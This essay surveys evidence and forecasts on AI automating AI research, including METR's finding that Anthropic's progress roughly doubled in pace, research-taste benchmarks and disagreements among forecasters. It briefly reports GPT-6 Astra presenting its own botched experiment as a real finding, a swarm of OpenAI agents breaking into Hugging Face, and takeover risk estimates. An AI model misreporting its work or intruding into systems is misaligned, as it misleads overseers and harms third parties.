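If AI does 90 percent of the work on a research project almost instantly, and people take as long as ever to do the other 10 percent, the project takes a tenth as long as before. Making AI better at its 90 percent can't speed the project up any further. If AI does 99 percent of the work, the project can go at most 100 times faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models the speed-up in any field as depending on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

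*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve. Greater efficiency means more research output from each chip on tasks AI already does, which works like adding more AI researchers. Greater capability means AI can do a larger share of the tasks. In the example, efficiency brings the project closer to its tenfold limit, but only capability can raise that limit.

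Each time the human share of the work halves, the maximum speed-up doubles, so a fall from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5 raises the maximum from 10 times to 20 and then 40. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research that feed into one another. They find that if the automation of software and hardware research advances fast enough, growth can in principle become explosive even though some tasks are hard to automate.

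An explosion is also easier to reach when progress in one field speeds up progress in another. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware raises that field's own yearly gain by 0.6 percent and the other field's by 0.5 percent. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1 percent, each field's yearly gain rises by 1.1 percent, which is more than enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share their improvements, research as a whole can similarly accelerate itself even if no single organisation could do so alone.

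In the model's other feedback loop, better AI brings in money that pays for more research and more chips. This could loosen the limit on compute, but it takes longer than improving software.

Nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last. A common guess is research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies with mixed results. In one, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's, while another found AI had weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

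### Data and the physical world

According to a projection cited by Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. People may also struggle to provide useful training examples for systems that outperform them. In programming and mathematics, developers already get around this by training models on the models' own successful attempts.

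An AI can test changes to a training program in the same way, so a shortage of data might slow the feedback loop itself only a little. The shortage could matter much more in fields such as biology, where progress may depend on physical experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret.

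## What do measurements inside AI companies show so far?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

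METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores covered unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, so it relied on the company's records and on what employees told it.

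### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It covers only well-specified tasks, those that someone can state clearly and grade.

| Estimate | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
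| Anthropic's capabilities index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A pace of 1.9 times means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes uncertainty about which models to include and how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Changing the assumption about difficulty gives the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore the better guide to what the index can show.

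Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue for a single jump in the spring of 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate. The company's newer, unreleased models continue the steeper line, which makes a lasting change of pace more plausible.

METR gave two possible reasons why the figure was lower, at 1.4, when it included every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent speed-up was only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors' scores would distort the trend. The first possibility resembles nostalgebraist's argument that Anthropic sped up later than OpenAI did.

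METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled, an 80 percent share would mean that AI alone had raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

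### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on the removed material.

The hidden parts include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI and its analysis of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) does report the conclusion of that analysis, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The economic estimates of substitution could not settle this question, and outsiders cannot check METR's answer.

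The missing evidence would probably not settle the question. METR says much of it can be interpreted in several ways, and not everyone on its team agreed on the twofold figure.

### Why a doubled pace takes more than doubled output

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps.

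1. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute and software efficiency each double twice a year, so effective compute doubles four times. To reach eight doublings while training compute still contributes two, software must contribute six, which is three times as many as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
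2. Better software takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at its old rate. AI's contribution must keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary boost is about tenfold.

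Under the same assumptions, doubling each researcher's output would make software progress 1.41 times as fast, giving about 2.8 doublings a year instead of 2. Training compute adds another 2, so the total would rise from 4 to 4.8 doublings a year, an increase of only about 20 percent.

The second step depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well. The table shows the result of that step for other elasticities. It uses the formula from the discussion of compute bottlenecks and assumes equal weights and an unchanged supply of compute for experiments.

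| Elasticity | Labour needed for software progress 2 times as fast | Labour needed for 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 0.7 | 5.4 times | 26 times |
| 0.83 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 6 times |

METR's finding is therefore hard to reconcile with a very low elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could not quite double the pace of software progress. Either chips limit research less than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI has also helped researchers get more out of each experiment, or AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks.

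Cotra notes that a tenfold boost is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they reported an average boost of about 12 times to their own work from the most capable internal model. METR called these polls very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised a more formal Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". Since Cotra's figure is also a guess, the two figures may agree by coincidence.

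### The companies' own figures

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code to the company's software each day as in 2024. Some accounts use 2021 to 2024 as the baseline, but this makes little difference because the rate was constant over those years. The rate began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models began working on their own for longer.

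Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would imply if a line of code were still worth as much as it was before 2025. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. This result depends mostly on the assumption about the value of a line, which may not hold because AI can easily write long-winded code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

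OpenAI published a different measure in September 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Its staff were also running more experiments and giving agents more complex tasks. Running time does not measure useful work, since an agent that spends a day on a dead end counts as much as one that spends a day solving the problem. OpenAI acknowledged that people still had to steer the work and that its researchers had more compute than before, which makes the effect of the agents hard to isolate.

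Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed-up from AI have been close to METR's, though the company presented them differently to the public. Its public risk report in August 2026 described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, an unpublished version gave a central estimate just below twofold and treated a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the unpublished version that one of the company's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

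The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mostly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it had already done so.

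### Can AI choose good experiments?

AI could also speed up research by choosing better experiments. This skill is part of research taste, which many people expect AI to master late. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste on eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The test divided the work between two AIs to separate judgement from programming skill. The model under test described each experiment in words and interpreted the results, while a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one data-centre chip for up to 40 hours.

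Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, attempted the same problems under the same conditions. They had no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts worked on each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each as the standard.

The main measure is a model's compute multiplier, which is how much less computing it needs than an expert to reach a given score. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled every three months since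 then.

The models' final scores, by contrast, have not accelerated. Measured against the experts' results and ignoring the computing used, they have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. To see how both findings can be true, suppose that each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a score.

| Hours used | Expert's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

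The model matches the expert's final score in a quarter of the time, so its compute multiplier is 4, but its final score is only 20 percent higher than the expert's. If the multiplier doubled to 8, the model's final score would still be only 30 percent higher than the expert's. When returns diminish like this, a small improvement in results corresponds to a large saving in compute.

The compute multiplier is arguably the more relevant of the two to the feedback loop, because chips for experiments may be the scarce input. A multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. If compute and labour matter equally, as Cotra assumes, this would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if the recent trend continued and applied to research at the leading companies, the AI Futures Model's median date for superintelligence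 would move from mid-2030 to late 2028.

Both conditions are uncertain. The trend covers less than a year, and the problems are easy to check and give quick feedback. A model that makes good use of 40 hours on one chip may be no better than an expert at deciding which idea deserves a month on 10,000 chips. TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it does not test whether AI can find problems worth solving.

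### Work that no computer can grade

Epoch AI gave the leading models tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100 percent means Epoch would be willing to hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent.

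A result that meets 65 percent of the requirements still fails, because a person has to find and fix the faults. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and an employee who trusted that conclusion would have been worse off than with no experiment.

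The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to learn from, Fable 5.1 included too much information, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple chart. Hong found that no model met the employee standard in the November round either, not even Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's capabilities index.

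The gap is even larger in freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI can complete a real project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. That rate is low, but it has risen quickly from the 2.5 percent that the best model achieved when the index first appeared. At Epoch, Hong and colleagues have already dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

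Some of the best-known evidence against relying on benchmarks or people's impressions dates from 2025. In a METR trial in the first half of that year, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20 percent slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). The programmers believed the tools had made them faster. When an AI agent attempted some of the same tasks, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely satisfied a human reviewer (METR, *June August 2025 progress report*, 2025).

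Those results concern the tools of early 2025, so they cannot show whether today's tools help. METR began a second trial in August 2025, but many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those most likely to refuse probably gained the most from AI, so the trial would have understated its benefit. Programmers who ran several agents at once also could not reliably report how long each task took. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find a comparison group that will work without them.

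None of this contradicts METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic. An AI that cannot do a whole job to a professional standard can still help a researcher try many more ideas. METR mostly found AI assisting people, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. But given the evidence from real work, the estimate applies only to abilities that a computer or a clear answer key can grade. AI could be improving at quite a different pace in other kinds of work.

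### Has the pace changed once, or is it still rising?

A doubled pace could be a one-time change, after which progress settles into a faster exponential, or an early stage of a continuing acceleration. Only a continuing acceleration would be the start of an intelligence explosion, and one year of data is hardly enough to distinguish the two.

The table shows two invented histories of a capabilities index that used to rise by 10 points a year. In one, the pace doubles to 20 points a year in October 2025 and stays there. In the other, the pace climbs steadily from 10 to 30 points a year over the first year, and keeps climbing at the same rate.

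| Points gained since October 2025 | Pace doubles once | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 10 | 7.5 |
| October 2026 | 20 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 30 | 37.5 |
| October 2027 | 40 | 60 |

During the first year, the two never differ by more than 2.5 points. Epoch's published score for GPT-6 Astra changed by three points within weeks, so an observer in October 2026 could not have told the two apart, though the difference would be obvious a year later.

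Combining data from several companies can also mislead, because the total can accelerate even when no single company does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of the leading AI companies' revenue. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026, though on a logarithmic chart it looks close to a straight line, the sign of steady exponential growth. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of three or four each year and Anthropic's by a factor of ten. Total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, which did not require either company to grow faster. Record scores on a capabilities index can mislead in the same way, as nostalgebraist describes.

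Li and colleagues work out how much data an observer would need in the best case. In their mathematical model, improvements to software arrive at random times, and each raises efficiency by the same percentage. In a steady exponential, the average wait between improvements stays the same. In an explosion, the waits get shorter, but chance makes any single wait longer or shorter than the average, so it takes many of them to reveal a trend. The number of improvements needed is approximately:

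n = (12 × z² ÷ ℓ²)^(1/3)

Here z sets how much error the observer will accept, and is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance of a mistake in either direction. The quantity ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. It equals (λ − β), from the standard growth equation, times the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement raises efficiency.

The next table applies the formula to Chan and colleagues' central estimates, in which λ − β is 0.39 and software efficiency initially doubles about every 4.5 months. The last column gives the average date when software efficiency becomes infinite in the model, after which a warning would be useless.

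| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time they take | Model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 7 months | month 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 11 months | month 17 |
| 100% | 8 | 17 months | month 19 |

An observer can see the acceleration before half the time has passed if progress comes in many small steps, because chance averages out, but only near the end if it comes in a few large ones. The bottom row is the least accurate because the formula works best for small improvements.

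Li and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Their observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows the original pace exactly and chooses between only two possibilities. People outside the companies would need longer than the table suggests, because they see a new model every month or two, each containing an unknown number of improvements, and have to allow for temporary speedups. Employees might need less time, because they can also see how experiments are going and how much of the work AI is doing.

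In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

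## Why do forecasters in industry, academia and independent groups disagree?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest. In November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they mainly disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo above 50, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference.

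In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) breaks the belief that superintelligence is near into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than people, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim is about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Many sceptics accept the direction of at least the first claim, and most of the disagreement is about speed.

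### What company leaders know and want

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The essay gives no date for superintelligence. Its most specific forecast came after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Amodei worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

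In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His forecast describes what he expects if nobody slows AI development, and he is campaigning for a slowdown.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that early results from training reasoning models convinced him one night in mid-2023 that machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" would arrive in his lifetime. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes Pachocki's newer "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Pachocki thinks the systems of the next few years will probably bring jumps at least as large as the recent ones. He also points out that AI doesn't need to match every human ability to become very useful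 or very dangerous, which is a lower bar than many forecasters use.

This forecast partly describes what OpenAI plans to do. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but is prioritizing self-improvement and automating alignment research. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company aims by March 2028 to have an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI says it has already met its September 2026 target, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, but it judged this by its own metrics.

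Both men have seen models and data that outsiders have not, and both work for companies that need investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. This financial interest could bias a forecast in more than one way. Investors may pay more for a company whose product is about to improve itself, and limits on everyone's progress could protect the leader. But talk of catastrophe also invites regulation.

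I think the private evidence is a bigger problem than the motives. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which gives Amodei's claim some outside support, but METR studied only that company and had to withhold much of what it saw.

### Views from universities

Academic and industry opinion overlap. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes a September 2026 white paper whose authors include the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Microsoft, and a co-founder of Anthropic. They warn that a year's worth of advances could happen in weeks, but they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain because limits such as scarce computing power or long training runs could prevent it.

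OpenAI's chief scientist can sign that paper and still strongly expect recursive self-improvement. The two positions are compatible because AI could do most AI research without progress accelerating for long.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late-2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. Most respondents gave the argument for this at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

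The survey respondents' dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. In aggregate, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents answered from a general impression. The survey also predates reasoning models and coding agents.

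The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from the adoption of those products. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to benefit factories fully because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. They expect similar delays with AI as organisations, workers and laws adjust.

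This argument is mostly about AI's effects, so it could hold even if AI automated its own research in 2027. But they also doubted that AI would do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. A superintelligence with those limits would be less powerful than the one Kokotajlo has in mind.

### How the AI Futures Project makes its forecasts

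The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the independent group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that AI can do all the work of the best programmer at an AI company by March 2027, and then estimates how long it would take to become wildly superhuman. The group's newer model follows AI through several milestones:

- An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
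- A Superhuman AI Researcher does the same for research. A company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

Forecasting the first milestone takes little more than arithmetic. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. He assumed that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

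Errors in the starting point change the result fairly little. If AI was making programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the same calculation gives about May 2029. If the gain was doubling every three and a half months, it gives November 2027.

The group also extrapolates from METR's coding tests and from revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The full model then adds the feedback loop in which AI speeds up software research. Since August, it has also accounted for the time needed to train a model before new methods can help, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

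Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the group admits that it may have subconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the dates by which three forecasters each thought an Automated Coder would arrive, at three levels of probability.

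| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three colleagues use the same model and assume that developers go as fast as is technically possible. Their early dates nearly coincide, but their late ones are 40 years apart. Lifland moved his dates later mainly to allow for mistakes that nobody has noticed. He had similarly adjusted the group's previous model, moving its date for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks better. He also suspects that a shortage of training data will slow progress a little. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent.

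### Has the project been right so far?

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions with what had happened and found that, on the quantitative measures, AI had progressed at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, newer data suggested about 75 percent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on how one combined the measures.

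Some of the scenario's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best score reached only 74.5 percent. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. Most of its descriptions of 2025 were accurate, such as AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, since it predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one, which had not happened.

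This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, even considering that its creators graded it themselves. But it covers only the period before takeoff. AI 2027 puts the whole transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, and a nearly correct forecast of 2025 revenue is little evidence that the transition will be so short. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed this estimate back by up to a year because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

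The group has moved its dates both earlier and later. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, put fully automated coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the change and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

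The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Forecasts that move two years in eight months are very sensitive to recent news, though ignoring it would be worse.

### One report and a large revision

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only about a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

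They calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80 percent of METR's estimated doubling in pace to AI, on a logarithmic scale, gives a similar figure (2^0.8, or 1.74). The speed-up was about five months ahead of AI 2027's timeline, though most other measures were behind it. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

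Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report for their own work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
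| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

A figure that Patel takes from Anthropic illustrates the third method. Claude "led" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Most of these dates fall within a year of one another, but the methods are not independent, because several start from Anthropic's data or from METR's study of Anthropic. An error in that shared evidence would shift those dates together. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times the old one, and the logarithmic calculation then gives an AI speed-up between 1.2 and 2.4.

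I trust the February 2027 date least. Selecting the few runs that match a surprising observation makes sense if the model is right and the world is on one of its faster paths, but it works badly if the model is wrong in some other way, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had failed. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later because those runs accelerated less sharply.

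### Three people who expect it sooner than before

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a roughly even chance of transformative AI by 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to about 2040. In November 2026, she called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. A doubled pace means Anthropic's researchers may already be getting about ten times as much done, and better AI should speed them up further. If the acceleration compounds this way, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

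Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. It holds only if AI's help continues to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The doubled pace shows that AI has helped research a great deal so far, but not that this will continue.

Patel changed his mind within about three months. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. By 2030, and plausibly in 2027, he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. His argument from mathematics has four steps:

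1. In fields where a computer can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.
2. AI research is such a field, because a new training method either makes models better or does not.
3. AI research suits today's systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a long list of solved problems is only a partial help. An AI company mostly wants methods that work, whether or not anyone understands them.
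4. AI already works about ten times as fast as people, so once it matches the best researchers, progress will speed up enormously.

The second step is the weakest, because a training method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and large tests are slow and expensive. AI can therefore practise the small-scale part of AI research as it practises mathematics, but it gets far less feedback on the rest.

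In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the abilities Patel describes. Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because they can't learn as people do, and he still thinks it naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. His new forecast is about AI research, which may need less of that kind of learning.

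Paul Christiano's change of view is more surprising, since his 2018 post is the standard case for a slow takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano gave a longer timeframe in a Toronto lecture the same month, where Forbes Australia quotes him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

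The old and new views do not directly contradict each other. Christiano's slow takeoff was quick by ordinary standards, and he never ruled out a fast one. But if world output doubled within a year before 2030, it would probably not have doubled over four years first, so the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test. A takeover could also happen before output had risen much, and this test would not detect it.

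Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He thinks the revisions that followed METR's report are in the right direction, though he worries that some go too far. He also thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

### The case for a slower pace

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects progress to be very rapid compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

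Suppose the strength of the loop is the amount of further improvement that each improvement produces. At a fifth of the necessary strength, 1 unit of progress becomes 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25. At a tenth, the total is 1.11. Self-improvement would then add 11 to 25 percent to progress before fading.

Other estimates put the loop much closer to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues very loosely estimate that it is too weak by a factor of only 1.7. Naam also says that forecasters need better data.

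*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the rest of Naam's case. OpenAI's data shows AI automating only short stretches of the research process. Returns diminish, so each gain in ability should speed research up by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He published that in September, and METR's report has since weakened it considerably, though not his argument about diminishing returns.

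The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated. But as Smith explains, they find that each unit of progress has become more expensive, and infer from an economic model that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. In March, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a similar position in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He expected a year or more of rapid progress with the help of excellent coding assistants, but no fast takeoff.

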